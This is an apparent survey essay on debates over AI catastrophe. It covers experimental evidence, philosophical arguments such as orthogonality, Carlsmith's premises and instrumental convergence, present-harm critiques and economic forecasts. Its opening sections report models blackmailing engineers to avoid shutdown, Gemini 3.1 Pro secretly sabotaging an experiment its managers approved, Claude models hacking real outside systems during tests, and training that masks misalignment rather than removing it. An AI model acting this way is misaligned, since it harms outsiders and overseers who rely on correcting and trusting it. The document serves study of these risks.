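Computer scientists who treat advanced AI as a possible adversary now have experimental evidence as well as theory. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported tests that placed models from across the industry in fictional workplaces, where a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it or to avoid being replaced. Some models blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

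In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training produce such an improvement and whether it carries over to new situations. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose initial training came before the test was published and so could not have included the scenarios. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

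| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

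Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although the examples closely resembled the test. Training on advice to users worked as well as the best set of similar dilemmas and used a small fraction of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

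An improved test score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those used to test it, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Computer scientists who treat advanced AI as a possible adversary expect this problem with any test a developer can train against.

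Their explanation of the misbehaviour fits that framing less well. They looked for signs that training had rewarded it and concluded that this was not the cause. They think safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversation, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on patterns from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

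A model might blackmail an engineer because the situation resembles a thriller, or because it is patiently planning toward a goal, as in the theory that treats advanced AI as a possible adversary. The engineer is blackmailed in either case, but the remedies differ. Better training data might stop a model from imitating bad behavior, but a model with hidden goals could pretend that the training had worked.

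### What a model can do and how often it will

Critics often object that these experiments show what a model can do under pressure, not how often it would do so in normal use. Researchers write the scenario, give the model a tempting way to misbehave and often revise the details until something goes wrong. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they searched deliberately for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so they present their rates as rough estimates.

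In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project at an AI company objected to an experiment, but its managers approved it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took one secret action. The other ten models took no secret actions in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

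Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked most often that the situation might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so these few runs do not show that suspicion caused the sabotage. The zeros for the other models are not very reassuring, because a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error.

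Defenders of the experiments reply that a first test should show whether a failure can happen, not how often it does. If a developer claims that a model will not sabotage its work, a single case refutes the claim, and researchers can then study the failure before it happens outside the laboratory. Rare failures also matter when a system performs many tasks, since an agent that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks would do so 100 times in ten million.

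They can also point to incidents with real victims. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

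The institute deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did then, and ran the model with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. These conditions were still unusual, so the figure of nine in 43 can't be applied to everyday use. But the model actually harmed outsiders, and nobody had written a story to tempt it into doing so.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company searched for more by scanning about 481 million records of model activity and having Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious.

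Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, and nine in 43 is about one in five. The rate of misbehavior depends mostly on the situation, so neither figure applies to models in general. Most of the 481 million records probably involved no opportunity for the model to attack anyone, while the British exercise set a capable hacker to work with an open connection. The remaining dispute is about how often future systems will be in dangerous situations.

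People also frame the cause of the four incidents differently. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic of the company pointed out that it had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals", and had later backed away from the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Attacking a target in an apparent simulation is much more excusable than knowingly attacking a real one. Someone who suspects an adversary would still ask why Claude did not notice that the target was real or, if it did notice, why it did not stop.

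### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival account in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to visions of the future, both hopeful and fearful, that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

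Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. Many heads of AI companies predict that superintelligence will overcome such limits. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

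Medicine is an example of slow adoption, or diffusion. An AI system may propose promising drugs very quickly, but patients benefit only after clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Having more candidate drugs would not make each trial proportionately shorter. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators might change. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

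If AI's effects arrive over years and through many separate institutions, then governments, companies and professions have time to notice problems and correct them, and society's safety does not depend on one developer getting one model right. This also suggests that the burden of proof should vary with how a model is used. A hospital would need much more evidence than a marketing department using the same model.

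They prefer to rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so aligning one company's model doesn't protect anyone from the others. Defences outside the model work regardless of the model's goals. In one small case, the deletion of PocketOS's database, a 48-hour delay on deletions would have helped whether the agent was confused, hijacked or hostile. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of many defences.

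Slow adoption offers less protection if the danger begins inside the AI companies. A company can give its own agents access to its code and computers without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic's August risk report treats some kinds of misalignment as more likely to cause catastrophic harm in internal use than in outside use. The greatest fear is that AI will automate AI research, so that each generation of systems quickly builds a more capable one while the rest of society is still adapting to the last.

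Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could fully automate research, and they have begun to test it. They argue that most evaluations use tasks with easily checked answers, and that AI has improved very fast on these tasks but does much worse on open-ended work. AI's recent successes with famous mathematical problems fit this pattern, because a computer can often check a proof. In their first experiments, agents built on leading models wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. These results are direct evidence against full automation of research in 2026 but weaker evidence about 2028, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

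Competition may also remove the obstacles that slow adoption. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies, governments and armies might have to hand decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checks, or lose to rivals that did. Software companies can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, while hospitals may take a decade, so the argument that AI will spread slowly is much stronger for some parts of the economy than others.

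### Present harm and the charge of distraction

AI ethics researchers are also interested in institutions, but they are less inclined to see the companies' growing power as an ordinary stage in the spread of a technology. In their sociotechnical framing, a hiring program can pass every technical test and still shut people out of jobs if its data reflect past discrimination and nobody has the power to challenge its decisions. They therefore give most weight to evidence of what systems are already doing to particular people, and their remedies include privacy law, competition law and stronger rights for workers.

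Some safety researchers accept much of this. Navaie writes that safety is not a property of a technical system in isolation. The sharper dispute is over which risks deserve attention, and it divides communities that seldom write together. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi, who teaches at a management institute in Tunis, argues that talk of extinction works mainly as an ideological distraction from the power of a few technology companies. El Louadi draws on Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from personal data. "AI is already killing us today," Whittaker told a conference in November 2025, citing unemployment, surveillance and disinformation.

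According to El Louadi, the distraction could do damage in three ways. It could direct money and political attention to machines that do not exist. It could let large companies escape rules on monopoly and privacy by presenting themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe. It could also lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

El Louadi also argues that the extinction scenario lacks evidence, and lists job losses, bias and concentrated power as observed risks, and superintelligent misalignment and self-improving AI as speculative ones. Part of the argument that self-improvement is speculative is weak. El Louadi calculated a line on one of the paper's charts from the growth of computing power and a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so the line had to show smooth progress without sudden acceleration. The paper also cites shrinking annual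 gains on a popular multiple-choice test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the leading models were answering about nine in ten questions correctly and had little room to improve.

The paper's statement that nobody had observed lethal misalignment is still true. The fall in the blackmail rate from 96% to zero gives some support to its claim that standard techniques keep reducing serious failures, although Kutasov and colleagues' work shows that a falling score can make a model look better behaved than it is. Since the paper appeared, Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so it is harder to separate observed risks from speculative ones than it was in 2025.

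In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. This is good evidence that the two worries do not compete in the public's mind. The experiments did not test whether they compete for research funding or legislators' time, where a trade-off is more likely because the amounts are fixed.

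Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future harms, arguing that both often have similar causes and that the same rules can address both. Two of their proposals, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help someone investigating a discriminatory system as well as someone worried about a deceptive one. Other measures divide the camps. A licence that only a few wealthy companies could obtain might slow the most dangerous research, but it would also strengthen the firms whose power worries Whittaker and Zuboff.

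Some people outside ethics research also fear that companies will use safety to shape the law in their favour. Mowshowitz, who considers the technical problems of AI safety unsolved, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.

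## How do philosophers argue for and against an AI catastrophe?

Computer scientists who plan for a hostile AI often assume that a capable system would resist a shutdown whatever its goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this assumption its standard form in 2012, and other philosophers have analyzed it critically since. They write out an argument as premises and a conclusion, then check whether the conclusion follows and whether each premise is true. This method shows what a person has to believe to expect a catastrophe and which step of the argument people disagree about, though it cannot show how future machines will behave.

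### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two claims about the goals of intelligent machines. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. There are a few exceptions, such as a machine that strongly wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

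The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that a company training a model to answer customers' questions will get one whose goal is to count grains of sand. But it does mean we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Although Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever capacity that understanding requires.

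The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine built to count sand, for example, would stop counting if it were destroyed or its goals changed. Together, the two theses suggest that a harmless-sounding goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour, because a very capable sand-counter would also have a use for the resources people live on.

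### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this worry into an argument about what could happen by 2070, with a probability for each premise. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

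| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
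| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt each premise. The second could be false because collections of narrow tools might do the work just as well. The fourth could be false because smaller accidents would warn people first. The fifth could be false because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

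The result depends heavily on the inputs. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%, while instead cutting the fifth from 40% to 5% reduces it to 0.6%. Small disagreements about several premises also compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

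A common criticism is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the estimated risk too low. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they may give 90% to a step that deserves 99%. Six steps at 90% come to 53%, and ten come to 35%, so splitting the same events into more steps lowers the estimate. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge the next one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage, the usual safeguards would have failed, and the next step might be much more likely than it looks now. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

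Carlsmith accepts the last point and would add a percentage point or two for it. He replies to the other points that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide conditions that must all hold. He also worked out versions with fewer premises, but chose their probabilities to agree with the original, so they are not an independent check. He says his estimate might be too high because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discusses the subject with are his friends and colleagues, who are unusually worried about it.

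### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the older argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first it means general ability like a human's, only greater, and in the second it means skill at reaching a given goal.

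Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, which makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. A machine with only the narrower skill would be more like today's chess programs, which deal only with the board and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a vastly improved Go program could work out that killing everyone would help it win, but could not arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

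Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument is "very much alive and kicking". One way to defend it is to accept that the machine could think about what is right but deny that it would care. Carlsmith uses the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing but would not make it see winning as the proper aim, even after it had learned what people mean by "right". Müller and Cannon anticipate this defence and answer that anyone who relies on it has to show that moral insight can exist without moral motivation, which philosophers have disputed since Hume and Kant.

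Their objection works against anyone who thinks the two premises alone establish the danger. It works less well against Carlsmith's version, which barely uses the word "intelligence" and lists specific abilities instead. Whether a system with those abilities would also acquire decent goals then depends on how developers train it. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable machine without general intelligence could do very great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage. They add that they may be wrong about the argument, and that with so much at stake the risk deserves investigation anyway.

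### How fast machines could improve

Bostrom's fuller case, in *Superintelligence*, also relied on speed. According to the singularity hypothesis, AI systems that can improve themselves will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A system that pulled ahead that fast could dominate the world before anyone could respond.

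Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this growth is implausible and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process would run at most ten times faster. Chips are approaching physical limits, and more computing power has not brought a proportional gain in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

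Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026 if the trend continued. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, recent AI progress that beat most forecasts does not refute Thorstad's argument, because he accepts that growth can be very fast for a while.

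*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, defends the hypothesis by separating a strong version from a weak one. The weak version is easier to support and, according to the paper, nearly as worrying for safety. The paper also uses a mathematical model to work out when strong growth would occur. Much depends on how useful copies of a researcher would be. Discussing the paper online, Davidson's co-author imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava. He expected the the copies to add about as much as the same number of new recruits, because the copies could retrain and equally good recruits would run out. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. If the critic is right, automating research would speed it up by less than the number of artificial researchers suggests.

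Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a singularity, and Thorstad commends the attempt to do without one. But slower growth makes the fifth premise harder to defend. People would have longer to react, rival AI systems would compete for power, and those systems would have to succeed with ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that AI could cause a financial disaster.

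### From useful to pursued

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates. The first is that power and resources would be useful to an AI if it had them. The second is that pursuing them would be its best course of action, given the effort, the risks and the alternatives. We would need the second claim to predict what the AI will do. In Gallow's example, most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, yet few seriously try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail.

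Gallow tests the second claim mathematically, assuming that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every outcome *W* then has a random desirability *D(W)*, and none is favoured in advance. The agent picks the option with the highest expected desirability. For an option *A*, this is the sum of *P(W) × D(W)* over all outcomes, where *P(W)* is the probability of *W* if the agent chooses *A*. When there are only two options, the agent is equally likely to choose either. When there are three or more, the agent is more likely to choose options whose results are easier to predict.

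This is because averages are seldom extreme. An option with one certain outcome may be wonderful or terrible to the agent, while the expected value of a gamble among four equally likely outcomes is the average of four random values and tends to be near the middle. If the desirabilities follow a bell curve, the expected value of the gamble varies only half as much as the value of the certain option. An agent choosing between one certain option and two such gambles would take the certain option about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

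Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving the agent's present desires and one towards choices that leave it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources, so his analysis does not support most of Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

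Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory and is more favorable to the thesis. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in it but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is therefore of little use for predicting how an office assistant will behave, but more useful for the systems that people who expect a catastrophe have in mind.

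The main weakness of Gallow's result is the assumption that an AI's goals are drawn at random, which Gallow grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. Developers train their models on human writing and on particular tasks. This training could make the models' goals more like ours, or it could reward them for finishing long tasks, where staying switched on and having more resources usually help. Experiments on how trained models misbehave address this question more directly than a calculation about random goals.

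*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) further argues that an AI may not pursue power just because power would be useful to it, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. An AI could want power and also care enough about people to stop well short of disempowering them all. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show that the AI would be almost wholly indifferent to the consequences. This objection applies only partly to Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires only some of the systems in use to seek power. It applies more strongly to his fifth, which requires those systems to be willing to disempower everyone and able to overcome people and any better-behaved systems on their side.

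### Starting from doom

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then consider how either premise could be false. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or people might ban the research. Even if AI does become that powerful, the systems might have goals that lead them to spare us, or people might manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

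Humanity dies out only if all four hopes fail, so the probabilities of failure are multiplied, and low estimates for each hope now make catastrophe more likely. Someone who gives each hope a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, ends up with a 66% chance of destruction. Reaching Carlsmith's 5% would require giving each hope about 53%. Someone who dislikes confident predictions may well give each hope 10%, and may also give each of six steps to disaster 50%, which puts the chance of disaster at only 1.6%. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) presents the reversal as a fresh way to think about safety. It is a useful check on one's estimates, but the choice of starting point is not evidence about AI.

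The estimated risk also depends on the period considered. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics who compared AI systems with nation states, point out that they are considering failures of alignment over thousands of years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. Even a 1% risk per century adds up to about 40% over 5,000 years. They also doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

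### Popular objections

Critics of the whole subject of AI catastrophe have mostly written for newspapers and blogs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three of the critics' arguments as premises and conclusions, without claiming to capture any one critic's exact view. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has taken a position in the debate by organising a 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development.

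The first argument, which El Louadi also makes, is that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. The group finds little evidence for this. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. But this reply is incomplete, because attention to present harms may have grown and still be less than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

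According to the second argument, AI disasters require human weakness, such as careless designers, reckless users or bad regulators. On this view, society should work on those failings, which it has reason to do anyway, and need not spend much on studying rogue superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument fails on either reading of "human weakness". If the term means familiar faults like carelessness, some disasters might not involve it, for example when separate groups of researchers each make a harmless advance and the combination is dangerous. If it covers every decision that ends badly, then disasters with any technology require human weakness, and the claim isn't informative about AI. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios.

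The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer is "don't build one", and others expect that people would notice the danger and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think that the chances after a superintelligence exists are worth little, because it could copy itself, break into weapons systems or make itself too useful to switch off. Here they assume the same abilities that Thorstad questions, so they will not persuade someone who shares those doubts. Their case about the earlier chances is stronger because it rests on past events. Models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading AI company joined the 2023 pause.

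### Slow catastrophes and present harms

So far, both sides have mostly pictured a takeover by a very capable machine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive kind of risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission does much harm.

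On the decisive view, a biased hiring program or a flood of false news is an ethical problem with no bearing on human survival. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction in an interview when he said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, such problems may become existentially serious as they add up. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of social risk that could do so: unaccountable systems, unfairness, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability. For example, years of fabricated news could leave people unwilling to believe their health authorities, while automation makes food supplies dependent on a few fragile systems. A pandemic that society would once have survived could then do far more lasting damage.

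This gives researchers who study present harms and those who fear extinction a reason to work on some of the same problems. A harm counts towards this kind of risk only if it makes society less able to withstand or recover from a shock, and an injustice to a small group may be very serious without doing so. The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows at what point society would collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves assessing such thresholds to other work. Carlsmith's 5% excludes this risk because his argument covers only systems that seek power.

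### What future people add

Philosophers also ask how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that without a catastrophe, humanity would survive for a million years at its present size of about eight billion, with people living for 80 years. About 100 trillion people would be born in that time. A measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would, on average, save 8,000 people now alive and allow 100 million future lives. If those future lives count as much as ours, even a very small reduction in the risk is worth more than most other good causes. Carlsmith accordingly places the greatest harms of misaligned AI in the long-term future.

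One can resist this at several points. Some philosophers hold that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Others doubt that anyone should stake so much on tiny probabilities. The future may also be much shorter than a million years. If other dangers bring a 1% risk of extinction every century, humanity can expect to last only about 10,000 more years, and the 100 million future lives shrink to one million. (Economists have a further reason to count the future for less, the discount rate.)

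Much of the case for caution does not depend on the value of future people. If a catastrophe killed everyone alive, a 5% chance of it would mean 400 million expected deaths, and no government would ignore a disease that posed the same risk. Carlsmith chose 2070 for his forecast partly because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. He also objects to how people would lose power. He thinks sharing the world with AI systems may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it and understand what they are choosing. That objection concerns the freedom of people now living and would hold even if the AI systems governed well.

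How much weight we give future people affects which disasters we should prevent first. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone, but if future generations count too, extinction is far worse because the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild. Someone who gives future people little weight therefore has less reason to prioritize existential risks over other catastrophes, and may prefer to spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war if those are more likely or would cost less to prevent.

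### Probabilities that nobody has tested

If the premises of a valid argument are uncertain, the argument leaves its conclusion uncertain too. Carlsmith calls his own estimate unstable, says that it moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and warns that his premises are too vague for a prediction market to settle. Meteorologists can check whether it rains on about 5% of the days for which they forecast a 5% chance of rain. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% this way, because there is no record of civilisations that built advanced AI.

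Evidence can still bear on some of the steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as separate claims so that researchers could examine the evidence for each. One such claim is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Gallow also concludes that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone and calls for more careful empirical work. Tests and accidents can show whether systems seek power and how often people catch them in time. They provide much less evidence about the fifth premise, because systems that people have contained are weak evidence about one they could not contain.

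## How do economists weigh growth against extinction?

Most economists who forecast AI's effects start from the record of earlier technologies, expect a modest rise in growth and leave out extinction. A smaller group includes extinction in models of human welfare and asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. They usually find that people should accept little, but the answer depends heavily on how much they assume extra wealth, longer lives and the distant future are worth.

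### Forecasts from past technologies

Steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers changed how people live, yet trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang make this point in an essay on why AI may not transform the economy soon, introduced in the forum post *Interesting shallow round-up*. Someone who sees AI as another such technology will expect growth to stay near its usual rate or rise a little.

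Task-based models give a second reason for modest forecasts. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as writing invoices or laying bricks. The productivity gain from a technology is the share of tasks it affects, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5% of the economy over ten years and cuts costs there by 14%, productivity rises by about 0.7%. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this method in 2024 to forecast a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Growiec's *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* contrasts that figure with the more dramatic scenarios that economists rarely publish.

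Forecasts like this depend on what AI could do at the time, and AI has since improved faster than most people expected. The share of tasks it can affect may therefore be much larger than 5%. The productivity forecast could still hold for some years, because companies are slow to reorganise around a new technology.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner point out that adding up tasks one by one also misses what happens when AI does research, because each improvement then speeds up the next. The method also fails if AI can do every task. The supply of people limits growth only as long as some essential work needs them. After that, the economy can grow by building more computers and robots, and output might grow almost as fast as computing power, which has historically grown by 20–30% a year.

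Economists who forecast 2% growth and those who consider 30% possible therefore disagree mainly about whether any essential work will be left for people. Most economists seem to expect that some will be left. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast only modestly faster growth even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. In online comments, Growiec complains that other economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be "a tool in people's hands". Forecasters who assume this have no reason to consider an AI system that takes control.

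### What "AI risk" means to economists

Economists who study innovation usually worry that companies develop and adopt new technology too slowly, because inventors receive only part of the benefit. Gans (2024) observes that people who call for a pause in AI claim the opposite, that adoption is too fast.

Many economists also use "AI risk" to mean something other than extinction. Duncan Weldon's *AI Risks* (2026) appeared in the Forum of the Clark Center, which is part of the University of Chicago's business school and regularly polls prominent economists. It was published in September 2026, after warnings from current and former Anthropic employees had made p(doom) a news story. Weldon mentions extinction and notes that cynics see why AI companies might exaggerate their technology's power before selling shares to the public. He then turns to risks that "few can afford to ignore" whatever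 they think of extinction: the overvaluation of AI companies, the economy's excessive dependence on a few of them, and the circular deals through which they finance one another.

AI investment is large enough to justify concern about a crash. Weldon quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that it will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Goldman Sachs considers this normal because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP. Both sides compare AI with railways and the internet, and a crash would be a familiar kind of disaster from which economies recover.

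A more dramatic statement, "We Must Act Now", appeared in July 2026. Organised by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists, it warned that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. According to Axios (2026), it began with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and soon approached 2,000. The only risk it names is large-scale job displacement. It calls for incentives, "guardrails" and institutions to steer AI but proposes no specific policy, which helped it attract economists of the left and right.

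The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu signed the statement despite his modest forecast, and defended it by arguing that the pursuit of AGI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". The public dispute was therefore about whether governments can direct a technology well, and neither economist's argument depended on a probability of extinction.

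### How much risk is faster growth worth?

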